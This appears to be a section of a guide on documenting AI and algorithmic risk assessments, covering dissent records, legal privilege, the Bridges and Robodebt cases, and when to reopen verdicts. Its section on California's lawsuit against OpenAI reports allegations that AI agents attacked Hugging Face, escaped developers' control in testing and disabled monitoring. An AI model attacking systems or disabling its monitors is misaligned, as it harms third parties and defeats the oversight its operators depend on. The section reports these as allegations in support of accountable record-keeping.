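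The standard comes with sample text to show what a good answer looks like. The sample is invented, and no company went through these events. In it, a safety team of eight splits five to three over whether a model is "Medium Risk". The three dissenters have different reasons:

- One finds some observations from a study of novices more worrying than its figures, and wants a higher rating as a precaution.
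- Another doubts that the testers attacked the model as hard as a well-funded adversary would, and wants four to six more weeks of testing before any release decision.
- The third expects the model's abilities to improve faster after release than the team predicts, and wants the company to assume that it will cross the next threshold within three months.

A panel of three outside experts reviews both sides over three days. It supports the majority by two to one, but says the minority's concerns are technically sound and should be addressed in some way. The chief executive and chief safety officer then discuss the case for two days. They keep the rating but bring forward the next evaluation, monitor certain kinds of query more closely, and consult biosecurity experts. The company also shares the two positions and the panel's decision with government AI institutes in Britain and the United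 States.

This is much more informative than "the team voted 5–3", but it doesn't answer every objection. An earlier re-evaluation addresses the third member's concern fairly well. But the second member wanted more testing before release, and the sample doesn't explain why the leaders decided against it. A team that copies the format should answer each dissenter separately.

STREAM also asks companies what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this before testing. In the sample, the company told the two government institutes in advance that it would raise the rating if the model met at least three of five conditions. One was that testers got past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. Assessment teams can also use conditions like these to decide when to reopen a verdict.

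The standard grades only the quality of the reporting. A company could get full marks for clearly describing weak tests, or a dissent that its leaders wrongly dismissed.

### Legal privilege

A written record can end up in court, so companies have a reason to write little or to put their lawyers in charge of it. Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence. The classic defence of privilege for companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), in which a drug company's lawyers had questioned managers about payments to foreign officials. The US Supreme Court refused to give the tax authorities the answers. The Court said that privilege exists to encourage "full and frank communication" between lawyers and clients, and that lawyers need the facts to give good advice. The lawyer on the CV team might write "some legal risk" instead of "probably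 unlawful" if rejected applicants could later read the note.

The court also limited privilege to communications. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an engineer can't make a test result secret by emailing it to a lawyer.

Lawyers can restrict what people find out by controlling the written record. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and strictly limited which company staff could see the conclusions. Some lawyers didn't want a written report. These restrictions reduced what the company could learn from the attack and left even less information available to the people whose data it had lost.

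If the logistics company's lawyer commissioned the bias test and marked it privileged, applicants with career breaks might never see figures that support a complaint. But a court might reject the label. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Privilege varies between countries and types of case. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that communications with a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged in EU competition investigations.

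Teams should usually put the test results, verdict and dissents in the ordinary record, and the lawyer's detailed reasoning in a separate opinion. The record still needs the legal conclusion and the facts it depends on, so that people can check whether those facts are still true. Disclosing the conclusion may weaken the company's claim to privilege, so the lawyer should help with the wording, but shouldn't decide whether engineers may write down what they measured.

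### What the Court of Appeal found wrong in Bridges

Judges sometimes examine an assessment years after the organisation wrote it. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned about 500,000 faces. The software compared faces in the crowd with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. It deleted faces that didn't match and alerted an officer to those that did. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras, took the force to court, lost, and appealed.

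Bridges won on three of his five grounds of appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). The first was that officers had too much freedom to decide where to use the system and whom to put on the watchlist.

The second was that the data protection impact assessment was deficient. The force had written it on the assumption that the system did not infringe the right to private life. The court found that the system did, so adding detail to the assessment would not have fixed it.

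The third concerned bias. British public authorities have a duty to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. The force had completed an initial equality assessment in April 2017 and never did another. The lower court saw no problem, since nobody had shown reason to think this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal replied in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) that this "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that authorities don't overlook relevant information. If they don't have the information, they must take reasonable steps to get it.

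The force also argued that officers checked every match before acting on it. The judges answered that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers, and that the check did not show whether the software was biased. The force could not leave that question to the manufacturer either, which had kept details of its training data confidential.

The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, and did not find that it was. It also rejected Bridges' argument that the system was disproportionate, since the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. The police still lost the case, largely because they had not asked questions they should have asked earlier.

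Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying problem as whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm for discrimination. In *Bridges*, the police had that duty. The duty would not apply to a private logistics company in the EU, but "we have no evidence of bias" is a poor finding in any assessment if nobody has looked for it.

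### What happened to the legal advice on Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used simple arithmetic, not AI, to calculate welfare debts. It spread a person's income evenly across the fortnights of the year, or of whatever period an employer had reported. For example, someone might earn A$13,000 in six months of work, then spend six months on benefits with no other income. That averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the system could treat this person as having had undeclared income while on benefits. Anyone who couldn't prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, could get a bill.

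Lawyers had warned about averaging before the scheme began. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the royal commission that investigated the scheme, which follows the advice from one year to the next:

| Date | Legal view | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services thought averaging might not be consistent with the law | A briefing told ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change. The later proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
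| Early 2017 | An in-house lawyer thought averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case | Officials gave this advice to the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, and at first left out the 2014 advice |
| August 2018 | A draft from an outside law firm concluded that the law did not permit averaging | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 |

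Over the same period, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging did not prove that people owed them. Officials dealt with those individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

The first warning was written and correct, but it didn't reliably reach the people who needed it. According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, the commission found no evidence that the 2014 advice itself went to the department developing the scheme at the time, although officials raised the concern with that department in early 2015. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* reports that the head of the Department of Social Services said she learned of the 2018 draft only in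 November 2019. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, criticised the in-house lawyers for a "remarkably passive approach".

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why they won't. It also recommended that departments circulating a proposal to Cabinet ministers attach legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. The Australian Government's *Government Response* accepted the first recommendation but accepted the second only in principle, because the government thought ministers would find short summaries more useful than full opinions.

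The short statement of the legal position in the 2015 proposal was wrong. Ministers may well prefer summaries, and an assessment team can reduce the risk of a similar error by having the lawyer who gave the advice approve the summary.

Better records can't stop people from hiding them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Department of Social Services officers who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that four other people, including a former chief counsel, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The investigators had thousands of documents, and the written advice helped them establish what had happened, but only after the scheme had harmed people.

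### California's case against OpenAI

A pending case may test whether an AI company's safeguards were adequate. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

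Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says that the state appears to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

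No court has ruled on these allegations. The parties may settle, or the case may be decided on whether OpenAI misled the public, without settling how good its safeguards had to be. If it goes to trial, what staff knew and wrote before July could matter a great deal. A written warning could help show that the attack was foreseeable, while a serious written answer could help OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office about an earlier ChatGPT lawsuit, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

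Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents had been able to disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. But he is using incidents that OpenAI allegedly didn't publish too, so withholding them also carries legal risk.

### When to reopen a verdict

A verdict applies to one version of a system, used in a particular way, under the law at the time. Article 35(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation requires controllers to review their processing against the impact assessment where necessary, at least when the risk changes. A team can make this more definite by naming the events that should reopen its verdict:

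- The use changes. The company might start using the CV tool for promotions, install a new version, or let recruiters stop reading rejected applications.
- Performance drifts. The tool may miss more good applicants as jobs and CVs change, even if nobody alters the software.
- A court or regulator makes a relevant ruling. The lawyer should check whether it affects the written opinion, including when the ruling concerns another company.
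- An incident occurs, such as a data leak, a successful complaint, or an applicant's evidence that the tool rejected them for a reason nobody had considered.

Without a numerical threshold for drift, people will argue about whether it has happened. Suppose that in the repeat test the CV tool rejected 814 applicants, 44 of whom were suitable. A random sample of 200 rejected applications should then contain about 11 suitable applicants. Recruiters who can't see the tool's ranking could assess such a sample each quarter, with 18 suitable applicants as the threshold. If the tool hasn't changed, chance alone would produce 18 or more only about 2.5% of the time, or roughly one false alarm every ten years. If the share of suitable applicants among those rejected doubled, a single sample would reach the threshold about four times out of five.

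The same sample would contain only about three suitable applicants with long career breaks, too few to show whether the gap between the groups had grown. The engineer would have to combine samples from several quarters or sample more applicants with long breaks.

Somebody also has to watch for these events and have the power to act on them. The company could name one person to do this and let any member of the original team, including a dissenter, request a review. The team needs to repeat only the findings the event affects, but the record should specify what happens in the meantime. If a new ruling makes using the tool unlawful, the company should stop at once. If the tool's performance has drifted, recruiters could work without its rankings until the engineer finds the cause.

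The team can find further triggers for reopening the verdict in the dissent record. In the CV case, the engineer expected recruiters to notice good applicants whom the tool had missed, and the rights specialist didn't. After three months, the company can count how many applicants rejected by the tool the recruiters invited to an interview anyway. If the blind samples suggest that 44 deserved an interview and recruiters invited only five, the specialist was right, and the team should reconsider the verdict.
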